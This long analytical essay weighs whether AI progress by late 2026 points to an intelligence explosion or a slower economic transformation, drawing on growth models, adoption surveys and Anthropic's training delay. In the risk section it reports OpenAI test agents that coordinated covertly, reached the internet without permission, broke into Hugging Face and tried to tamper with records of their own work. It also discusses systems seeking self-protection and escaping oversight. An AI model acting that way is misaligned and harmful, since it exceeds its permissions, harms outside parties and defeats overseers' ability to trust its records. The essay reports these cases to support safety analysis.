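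**Breadth of ability.** By late 2026 AI was extremely able in some fields. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams adds that AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software during the year. But Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks such as research. This combination of broad ability and large gaps matches the prediction in the middle column.

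**Autonomy.** Narayanan's September note responded to a chart in which Anthropic graded how far it had automated its work, with the highest level still at 0%. Narayanan warned against mistaking automated tasks for faster progress, let alone an explosion. He pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need their engineers and have not clearly given users better software. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI. This is a reasonable guess, though people have often misjudged which work that is.

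**Trend in the rate of AI progress.** METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which is below the three-year mark, and nobody has shown that it is still rising. This is the least settled of the five and the most important for telling a non-explosive transformation from an explosion.

The gap is widest in AI's spread through the economy, because most firms still barely use it. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he could easily have spent several weeks off work without thinking about AI. He called it "a rounding error in everyday life", attributed this to a lack of tangible new goods, and thought the revolution could take a century. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, leevinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

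Control over the leading AI models is concentrated in the handful of companies that build them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November stock market launch. The use of AI is much less concentrated. Nearly everyone has access, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That would change quickly if those few companies decided to keep their best models to themselves.

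Judged by these features, the world in late 2026 was not yet in a non-explosive transformation, because the inventions existed but had not yet spread widely. The first decades of a slow transformation would look like this, but the last year or two before an explosion might too.

### Which descriptions fit, and what would prove them wrong

The three grades fit AI fairly well. There is a good case that AI has reached the lowest grade in mathematics and software, where nobody could now persuade people to go back to working without it. It could reach the middle grade, but the paper's main sign of that grade is a pervasive rise in productivity, which would require far more firms to use AI seriously. No event could prove a classification false, but a jump from the lowest grade to the highest within a year or two would make the middle one pointless. The paper does not claim that AI will pass through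 each grade in turn.

Drexler's network of services matches how laboratories automate research but doesn't account for the dominance of general models. His central claim is that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than a set of services and no more useful. A laboratory would refute this claim if it handed its entire research process to one such agent and got better results than from separate systems under human direction. The 0% on Anthropic's chart suggests that nobody at the company had come close to doing this.

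Christiano's prediction looks shakier than it did in 2018. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI appeared, but AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis while most firms have carried on much as before. His prediction fails if output doubles within one year without first completing a doubling over four years. It can still come true if AI able to do nearly everything is many years off, or if the economy accelerates very soon. For output to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, growth would have to average 19% a year. If 2027 brought only the usual 3%, the next three years would need about 25% each. People who expect superintelligence by 2028 or so, and expect it to make output double within a year soon afterwards, are therefore predicting a fast takeoff by this test.

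"AI as normal technology" fits the contrast between mathematics and ordinary firms better than the other three do. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's abilities could advance quickly while its effects lagged, and their guide says that a new breakthrough should not count against them. But the lag is weaker support than it seems, because an explosion confined to a laboratory would also leave most firms unchanged for a while. Slow adoption is therefore evidence against a transformation already under way, but little evidence against one that starts suddenly in 2028.

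Some events would clearly count against them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear AI win at either would undermine their claim that human limits rarely matter much outside games like chess. Their timetable would be wrong if hospitals, banks and governments handed AI their most consequential work within a few years, without the slow reorganisation that electricity required. The most direct test would be a closed research loop. If a laboratory built one and the systems it produced still had to wait for clinical trials, building permits and cautious managers, the 2025 version of the thesis would have been right and Narayanan's later caveat unnecessary.

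## Would such a phase lead to general AI and a later explosion, or take their place?

A non-explosive transformation could last for generations, or an explosion could follow within a few years. Which happens depends on why no explosion has occurred yet. An explosion may be impossible, something may be delaying it, or people may be preventing it.

Suppose it is 2045 and AI has transformed most industries without an intelligence explosion. If an explosion is impossible because research always gets harder faster than AI can add to the research workforce, the transformation continues at a pace that depends on how much people spend on AI progress. If a shortage of chips or practical experience is delaying an explosion, the transformation may end the delay by paying for more chips and giving AI more experience. If rules are preventing an explosion, one could begin soon after a single country or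 company breaks them, and it would start with far more chips than existed in 2026. People in 2045 might struggle to tell which of these situations they were in.

Even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, AI could still surpass the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and only one relies on AI improving AI. In the other three, companies keep scaling up models, data and compute, researchers find a better method than today's neural networks, or many AGIs work together as one organisation. Millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, might already amount to a superintelligence. On these routes, superintelligence could take decades to arrive, through several waves of change.

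Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier" that could keep individual AI systems near the human level. Today's AI learns mostly from concepts people have already formed, and it may be unable to form new ones from raw data, as scientists have to. Genewein and colleagues think groups of such systems could still get well past the human level.

### Specialised systems or one general system?

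Specialised systems might do most of the valuable work, so that nobody needed a general one. A railway's timetabling software only has to schedule trains, and a system that does one job can be cheaper to run and easier to test. Genewein and colleagues think AI may become more efficient as it specialises, and the savings could pay for more systems and further specialisation. Drexler's network of AI services would work in much the same way.

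The systems wouldn't have to do every task, because people could fill the gaps. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the last one. This is optimistic about how easily people change jobs, but it shows that AGI might arrive late in a transformation and add little at first. AGI would matter more once the economy came close to the 20-fold limit, unless the remaining jobs were ones that people wanted humans to do, such as babysitting or singing.

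The opposing case is mostly about cost. Each specialised system needs its own data, training, testing and repairs, whereas a general model spreads these costs over all its users. Most jobs also combine different tasks. An accountant reads emails, interprets tax law and calms clients. If a separate system did each part, somebody would have to connect them. Nobody would build a special system for a task that one firm does twice a year, but a general model could attempt it.

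Companies have so far chosen general models, but they increasingly train them one skill at a time. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI, has an engineer spend a week fixing a single failure in a leading model. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, similarly describes firms that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, and thinks this approach would be doomed if the laboratories were close to a system that learns like a person. In groups of AI agents, specialisation is often superficial, according to Genewein and colleagues. The agents tend to be copies of one general model with different instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from dividing the work by skill.

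This makes it unlikely that specialised systems will take the place of AGI. A company that keeps adding skills to one model is gradually building a general system, whether or not its customers need one. The work may be affordable. Fixing a million failures at a week each would take about 20,000 engineer-years, or $6 billion if an engineer costs $300,000 a year. But this only works for failures people can notice and tasks they can score.

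Specialisation wouldn't rule out an explosion either, since the software loop needs AI that is superb at AI research, even if it is poor at everything else.

### Practice and the "Goodhart Singularity"

Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields, because an AI gets good only at what it can practise. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects automated researchers in an isolated data centre to produce systems that score ever higher on tests but disappoint outside it.

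Reed thinks programming is unusual because the internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. There is no public archive of the steps people took to close an investment round or negotiate with an armed group, so even an AI that learned a thousand times as much from each example would have none to learn from.

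Even a perfect simulator couldn't supply some of the information, because it doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge that no central planner could collect. Reed concludes that superintelligence will depend on slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy, and that AI companies might take over whole industries one by one to get the experience they need.

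In some fields, simulation can do more than Reed allows. Genewein and colleagues point out that wherever a good simulator exists, more computing power gives an AI more practice. Google DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge set of automatically generated tasks, and AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. But those games have fixed rules and clear winners. Genewein and colleagues also warn that recursive improvement may stall because nobody knows how to score general intelligence above the human level, which supports Reed.

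Others expect skills to transfer from one field to another. A reader replying to an article on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, wrote that many current abilities already come from "reasonably far generalization" and that this should continue. Reed answers that after more than a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning, the companies have produced no compelling evidence of such transfer. The many mathematical proofs AI has produced since he wrote don't settle the matter, because AI can practise mathematics without limit.

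The best reply to Reed comes from Forethought, which agrees that today's methods would need years or decades of data from every job. But it expects automated researchers to first invent a much better learning method that doesn't need millions of examples of each task. A new employee with no experience of a firm becomes useful within months. If an AI could learn that quickly, copies could start in thousands of occupations at once and share what they learned, so learning all of them might take about as long as learning the slowest one.

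Reed doubts that researchers working only inside a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. They would have code, mathematics, games and simulated offices, but nobody knows whether that is varied enough. His argument is therefore a good reason to think superintelligence would need deployment, but a much weaker reason to think deployment would take decades. It also applies poorly to AI research itself, because laboratories already have plenty of real problems to practise on in that field, so an explosion confined to AI research could still happen.

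### The slower loops through chips and factories

If the software loop doesn't cause an explosion, AI could still increase its own supply of computing power by designing better chips and building more of them. Each cycle of either process takes years, but they could start an explosion much later.

The growth equation shows how a software loop too weak to cause an explosion on its own could still contribute to one. Suppose r, the returns to research effort, is 0.6 for software. In Davidson's historical figures, r is about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. If artificial researchers worked on both, each doubling of cumulative effort would double the workforce 0.6 times through better software and five times through better chips, as long as companies kept spending the same amount on replacing their chips. An explosion requires the sum of the two to exceed 1, and here it is 5.6. Even if the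 true figure for chips were a tenth of the historical one, the sum would be 1.1. This calculation leaves out physical limits and slow laboratory experiments, either of which could sharply reduce returns on chip research.

Building more chips depends on industry as a whole. According to Genewein and colleagues, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar about 1.5-fold, so the supply of computing power has grown almost fourfold a year. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Once it stops doing so, the supply of computing power can grow only as fast as better chips and new factories, power stations and machine tools allow.

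Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast physical output could grow if robots did all the physical work. He uses 2017 US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Today there is little point in building extra factories, because nobody could staff them. Once robots can be built to staff them, an economy can reinvest most of what it produces. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology and no recursive self-improvement.

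Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to build them quickly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

This loop can't start until AI can do nearly all the work that people do in industry, including controlling robots, and Binder says current systems are not close to AGI. The loop could therefore lead from general AI to a later explosion, but not to general AI itself. Annual doubling is steady exponential growth and is slower than the recent growth in AI computing power, so an industrial boom at that pace would not by itself be an intelligence explosion.

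But it would remove the shortage of chips that may have stopped the software loop. Ten annual doublings would multiply the supply of chips about a thousandfold, and automated researchers could then run the large experiments they previously lacked the chips for. Binder also expects his assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because by then artificial minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better production methods.

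In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for output doubling every week, though that seems to depend on technology nobody has built. Their broader claim about physical industry is easier to accept, since a second robot factory needs materials and energy but no new ideas. A software feedback loop that died out in 2028 would be weak evidence against an explosion in 2045.

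### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic offers a small example of deliberate delay. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision.

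The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when training starts in January the company can use six more weeks of improvements.

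Waiting before using a new model for research would do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's estimates. The delays are short because researchers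 would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a reactor's control rod. The comparison is fair if the wait limits how quickly one round of the loop can follow another, but the reaction may keep growing if the rod is only slightly inserted.

### What lasting restraint would need

Restraint would last only if it covered AI research as well as the largest training runs. Lifland favours limiting the compute that companies can use for AI research. Amodei's proposed law would instead combine waiting periods, risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous models.

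Restraint would also have to apply to competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A report described by Fudan University similarly concludes that a pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, with effective checks that they had.

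Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far one country could get by itself. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a slowdown of a year or two could therefore use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei also calls for coordination with China on safety.

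National rules could still be a useful start. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers beginning with domestic regulation, whereas the group's earlier plan put international agreement first.

An agreement would also get harder to keep. If the compute needed to train a system of a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after five years a fixed limit on training compute would allow systems that would have needed about 240 times that limit at the start. Restrictions on research might slow that decline, but the limit would probably still have to tighten every year. The rewards for cheating would also grow. Binder points out that once an automated economy doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times the output of its rival.

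The growing supply of chips would be the other difficulty. If AI computing power kept growing almost fourfold a year while governments stopped companies from using AI to improve AI, the world would have about 700 times as much of it after five years. Anyone who broke the agreement could then run many more artificial researchers and experiments than at the start. A lasting agreement would therefore need to include chip tracking, and perhaps limits on chip production, even if it allowed AI to transform the rest of the economy.

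## How much could the economy change without an explosion?

AI could surpass people at most kinds of work and still raise economic growth only moderately. Most products depend on many different tasks, which are usually complements, as compute and researchers may be in a laboratory. A hospital with free and perfect diagnosis would still need surgeons and nurses, and the length of its waiting list would soon depend almost entirely on them. The formula that implies a ceiling on AI research when chips are scarce can also imply one for the whole economy.

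That ceiling can still be very high. Suppose that every task counts equally, that one unit of labour goes into each, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The formula then becomes:

output = 1 / (average, across all tasks, of 1 / amount of the task done)

At the start, every amount is 1, so output is 1. Now suppose AI does 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities for free. For those tasks, 1 divided by the amount falls to zero. If the displaced workers do nothing, the average across all tasks falls to 0.1, and output rises tenfold. If they all move into the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, the average falls to 0.01, and output rises 100-fold. Output can't rise further unless people get better at the remaining tasks or AI takes over more of them.

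A 100-fold rise requires growth of about 17% a year over 30 years, or about 8% a year over 60 years. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a 20-fold rise in 150 years. Either path would therefore transform society, and could happen without an explosion in AI itself.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity and on whether people can change jobs:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if displaced workers do nothing | Rise if they all move | Yearly growth if they move, over 30 years | Over 60 years |
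|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 12% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 17% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 215-fold | 2,150-fold | 29% | 14% |

Few accountants could retrain as surgeons, so the real outcome would probably lie between the two middle columns. Most of the gain also comes in the later stages of automation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move freely, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by only 23%. Automating 50% raises it 4-fold, 80% raises it 25-fold, and 90% raises it 100-fold.

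### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most models of an intelligence explosion, expects growth to speed up slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate what share of them machines did in each period. For American private business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Over that time, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth came mainly from handing tasks over to machines. If businesses had automated nothing new after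 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even though their existing machines would have kept improving.

Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT step "heroic", and their estimates depend heavily on it. If the true rate of task automation were half ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then consider what unlimited free AI would do today. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for about a third of the economy. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by less than 20%, assuming the displaced workers do nothing. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the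 labour on each, while the stock of machines stayed the same, the formula gives nearly 50%. Both figures are far below 100-fold because AI takes over only a third of the economy here, not 90% of all tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's main simulation adds a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. When they fit this loop to the history of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate.

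Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in that simulation in one number, which has a threshold of 1, like r, the returns to research effort in AI. They estimate it at 0.95, so the loop is just too weak to explode. Growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but only after far more than a century. The estimate is so close to the threshold, and rests partly on ChatGPT's answers, so it can't establish that the true value is below 1. The slow acceleration is a more robust result, because it comes from the weak links and would hold even if the number were slightly different.

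In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The loop's strength is then about 2, and growth nears 10% a year by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's newer slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), put growth in 2040 at 13% in the same case. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes. The faster one starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, roughly twice the long-run American rate, so the real economy has not followed it.

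Jones expects AI's effects to come slowly, but he still expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his views by the managing editor of the journal that published them, adds that better health could matter more to people than faster growth. A country whose people lived decades longer in good health would have changed enormously, even if its output grew by only 2.5% a year.

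### How long will the weak links be human?

The history behind these simulations gives sceptics some support. Computing power has become about 100 million times more plentiful since the early 1970s, while American growth has stayed at around 2% a year. But computers did only a limited set of tasks, and people still did the rest. If AI can learn almost any task, it could remove the weak links, the tasks that hold back growth.

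In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. It has a single stock of ideas, so advances in AI can't speed up AI research separately from the rest of science. Inventors also can't concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, where an invention would be most valuable. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. These are good criticisms, but Coey hasn't built the alternative model, and we can't tell from the criticisms alone how much faster growth would be.

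Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the bolder forecast that robots will match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. From then on, the elasticity between human and automated tasks would hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy. The forecast depends on AI's rapid progress at computer tasks carrying over to physical ones, which is much less certain. Jones's example of self-driving cars suggests that it may not. They were still spreading in 2026, more than twenty years after the robot car races run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

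Economists who forecast AI's effects are similarly divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. More benchmark results would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. Evidence about robots and about how quickly firms automate the last tasks in a job would help more.

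### What physical limits could do to wages

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu build physical limits into their model of the economy. They divide the economy into an "intelligence" sector, which contains everything people can do virtually, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, however much thinking they take. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and the economy needs the output of both sectors. AI might write superb lesson plans, for example, but somebody still has to teach the class.

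If the two sectors are complements and physical production stays fixed, each further gain in AI adds less than the one before, however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". With equal weights on the two sectors and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinite intelligence would only double output.

The effect on wages depends on a race between two forces. Cheap intelligence makes the whole economy more productive, which raises the value of physical work. It also pushes people out of virtual jobs, so more of them compete to use the same buildings and machines. Kording and Marinescu's simulations come out differently depending on how fast AI capital grows:

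| AI capital | Physical and virtual products | Wages while intelligence tasks are being automated | Wages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Complements | Rise, then fall | Not applicable |
| Doubles every six months | Complements | Rise throughout | Level off |
| Doubles every two years | Substitutes | Rise, then fall | Can rise without limit |

The first row is the paper's baseline. There, wages could rise for years because of AI and then start to fall because of more AI, so early results are not a reliable guide to later ones. The second row is closer to the recent growth in computing power. There, workers gain throughout the change, though the gains eventually stop.

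Jones uses radiologists as an example of the rising stage. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so better software makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for ride-hailing drivers, because AI could do their whole job.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't lower wages unless it also shrinks the share of workers in the intelligence sector, so that share offers a test. If it held steady, the world would not yet be on the falling part of the curve. A drop would be inconclusive, because the effect on wages also depends on how much output grew.

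Their evidence for saturation is weaker than their model. For example, they note that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. But this compares people who differ slightly and work with the same tools, so it is weak evidence about AI that could redesign the tools. The physical sector could also grow. In Binder's calculations, robots that build factories and more robots double physical output about once a year. Intelligence saturation therefore describes well an economy with advanced software and few robots, which could last for years, but perhaps not for generations.

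### How weak loops could add up

Other fields and the wider economy could make up for a weak software loop, just as better chips could. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field.

Their condition is that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Invented numbers show how this can happen when AI research alone would fizzle:

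1. Each doubling in software quality leads to 0.6 of a further doubling in software. On its own, this loop dies away.
2. Each doubling in software also leads to 0.3 of a doubling in chips. Chips work the same way in reverse, with 0.6 of a further doubling in chips and 0.3 in software. If both start with one doubling, the next round brings 0.9 in each, so progress still dies away, but more slowly.
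3. The extra output pays for more researchers, laboratories and machines, which add another 0.2 of a doubling in each field. The total is now 1.1, so every round brings more progress than the last.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and just 5% automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite output, within six years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, which many critics consider the hardest step. Growth models of this kind also usually place no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, an assumption that Epoch AI calls implausible. Six years is therefore a poor forecast, but the point about adding up feedback loops doesn't depend on that figure.

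Davidson and colleagues differ less from Jones and Tonetti than it seems. Jones and Tonetti's model also has a loop in which output pays for research, and its growth also explodes once machines take over the last weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The two teams differ mainly in the evidence they use to judge that speed. Jones and Tonetti use decades of data on American industry, which probably makes their main simulation too slow if AI is a break with the past. Davidson and colleagues use recent AI progress, which may be a poor guide to how fast work in kitchens and on building sites can be automated.

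*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can make everything, including more machines, and finds that this would change growth dramatically even without faster research.

### What adoption figures can tell

By late 2026, a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16% of American employees said they used it at work every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies saw some effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising.

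Figures for AI use depend a great deal on the question asked. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. A company with one subscription and a company that has rebuilt its business around AI both count as users.

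The trend is also hard to interpret. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, the Census figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Census Bureau then began asking about AI in any part of the business, not just in producing goods and services, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots the two periods separately for this reason. In the October 2026 data, the figure was about 41% for firms with at least 250 employees. Across all firms, adoption rose by about three percentage points a year before the change and about seven a year after it, but yearly growth relative to the starting level slowed from nearly 60% to about 40%.

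Businesses have reported only small effects from AI so far. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and cuts. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three.

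This is strong evidence that AI had not yet sped up the economy much, and that growth was nowhere near 17% a year. It fits Jones and Tonetti's main simulation much better than their fast one. It is weaker evidence about the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion would produce figures like these, but so would the first years of a much faster change, because most of the gains from complementary tasks come late. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, the economy looks the same for 75 years whether or not it eventually explodes. Low adoption hardly counts against Davidson and colleagues either, since their simulation needs only 5% automation outside software research.

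It would be more useful to measure how quickly tasks that only people can do are disappearing. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, half would be gone in about 41 years. Their fast simulation starts at 4%, which would take about 17 years. Halving the remaining tasks in five years, as the most optimistic forecasts seem to require, would take a rate of about 14%. A few years of good data could distinguish these rates long before total output could. Surveys of whether firms use AI can't supply that data, because a firm can adopt AI everywhere and still need people for the same final steps.

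## Which dangers remain without an explosion, and which shrink?

A slower transformation would give people more time, which would help a lot with some of the dangers of AI. Other dangers would still exist if progress took fifty years, because they come from what AI can do, who owns it and how much of society's work it takes over.

Chan and colleagues name three ways an explosion would raise the risk. Dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt. People could lose oversight of the systems that do the research. And whoever had the best AI could escape the checks that normally limit power.

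Steady progress helps most against engineered viruses. As Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. If AI became able to design both in the same month, an attacker would have a head start. If the same progress took ten years, governments could build vaccine factories first, though viruses would still spread faster than vaccines.

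How much oversight people keep depends on why no explosion occurred. If the loop stalled because people still had to do part of the research, those people could see what the systems were doing. Narayanan calls this human bottleneck a good thing, because people don't have to check every task as long as they can intervene at enough points. But if the loop stalled because chips were scarce or ideas got too hard to find, a laboratory could automate all its research and still progress slowly. Its staff would then lose the skills they need to spot faults, as they would in an explosion, but more gradually.

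The third risk includes both a sudden seizure of power and a slow accumulation of it. Steady progress makes a sudden seizure much less likely but doesn't prevent slow accumulation.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's. Now suppose the leader starts to progress ten times as fast, and the rival does the same six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If software can improve that much, the leader's is then about 10,000 times as efficient as the rival's.

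Chan and colleagues say that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A 2.5-fold advantage in software doesn't seem enough to do that, but a 10,000-fold advantage might be. Without an explosion, a company or country would need to stay ahead for years to gain a decisive lead, and its rivals could copy it, form alliances or regulate it in the meantime.

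A single AI system would also be less likely to take the world by surprise. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) calls such a surprise the stereotyped image of an AI catastrophe and thinks that picture is probably wrong. The faster the takeoff, though, the closer his expectations come to it, because people would have less time to deploy AI widely before the crucial events took place inside one laboratory.

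### Repeated chances to correct mistakes

When AI improves steadily, weaker systems will probably fail before stronger ones, and people can learn from the failures. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 internal agents that were isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. These agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, and developers learned about the behaviour from them.

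Regulators who need two years for each new rule would get fifteen attempts in a thirty-year transformation and none in a one-year transformation.

But more attempts help only if fixes improve as fast as the potential harm grows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to offset the greater harm they could do. As an invented example, if failures became half as common each year while the damage from each one tripled, the expected damage would rise by half every year and be more than seven times as high after five years.

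People also have to understand the warnings and act on them. Christiano suggests that if people promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a real solution. Some systems might also behave well until nobody could stop them. And people may ignore clear evidence, especially if a rich industry encourages them to. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

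### Dangers that don't depend on speed

The machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna thought an explosion relatively likely, but said she would expect general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if she knew that one was impossible. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, gives six reasons:

- Researchers, companies and governments all gain from building the most powerful AI they can as quickly as they can.
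- Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
- Systems do what people asked for in ways nobody wanted. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to design a circuit to produce a regular signal instead made a crude radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers.
- People struggle to specify everything they care about. A self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport quickly has no reason to avoid pedestrians.
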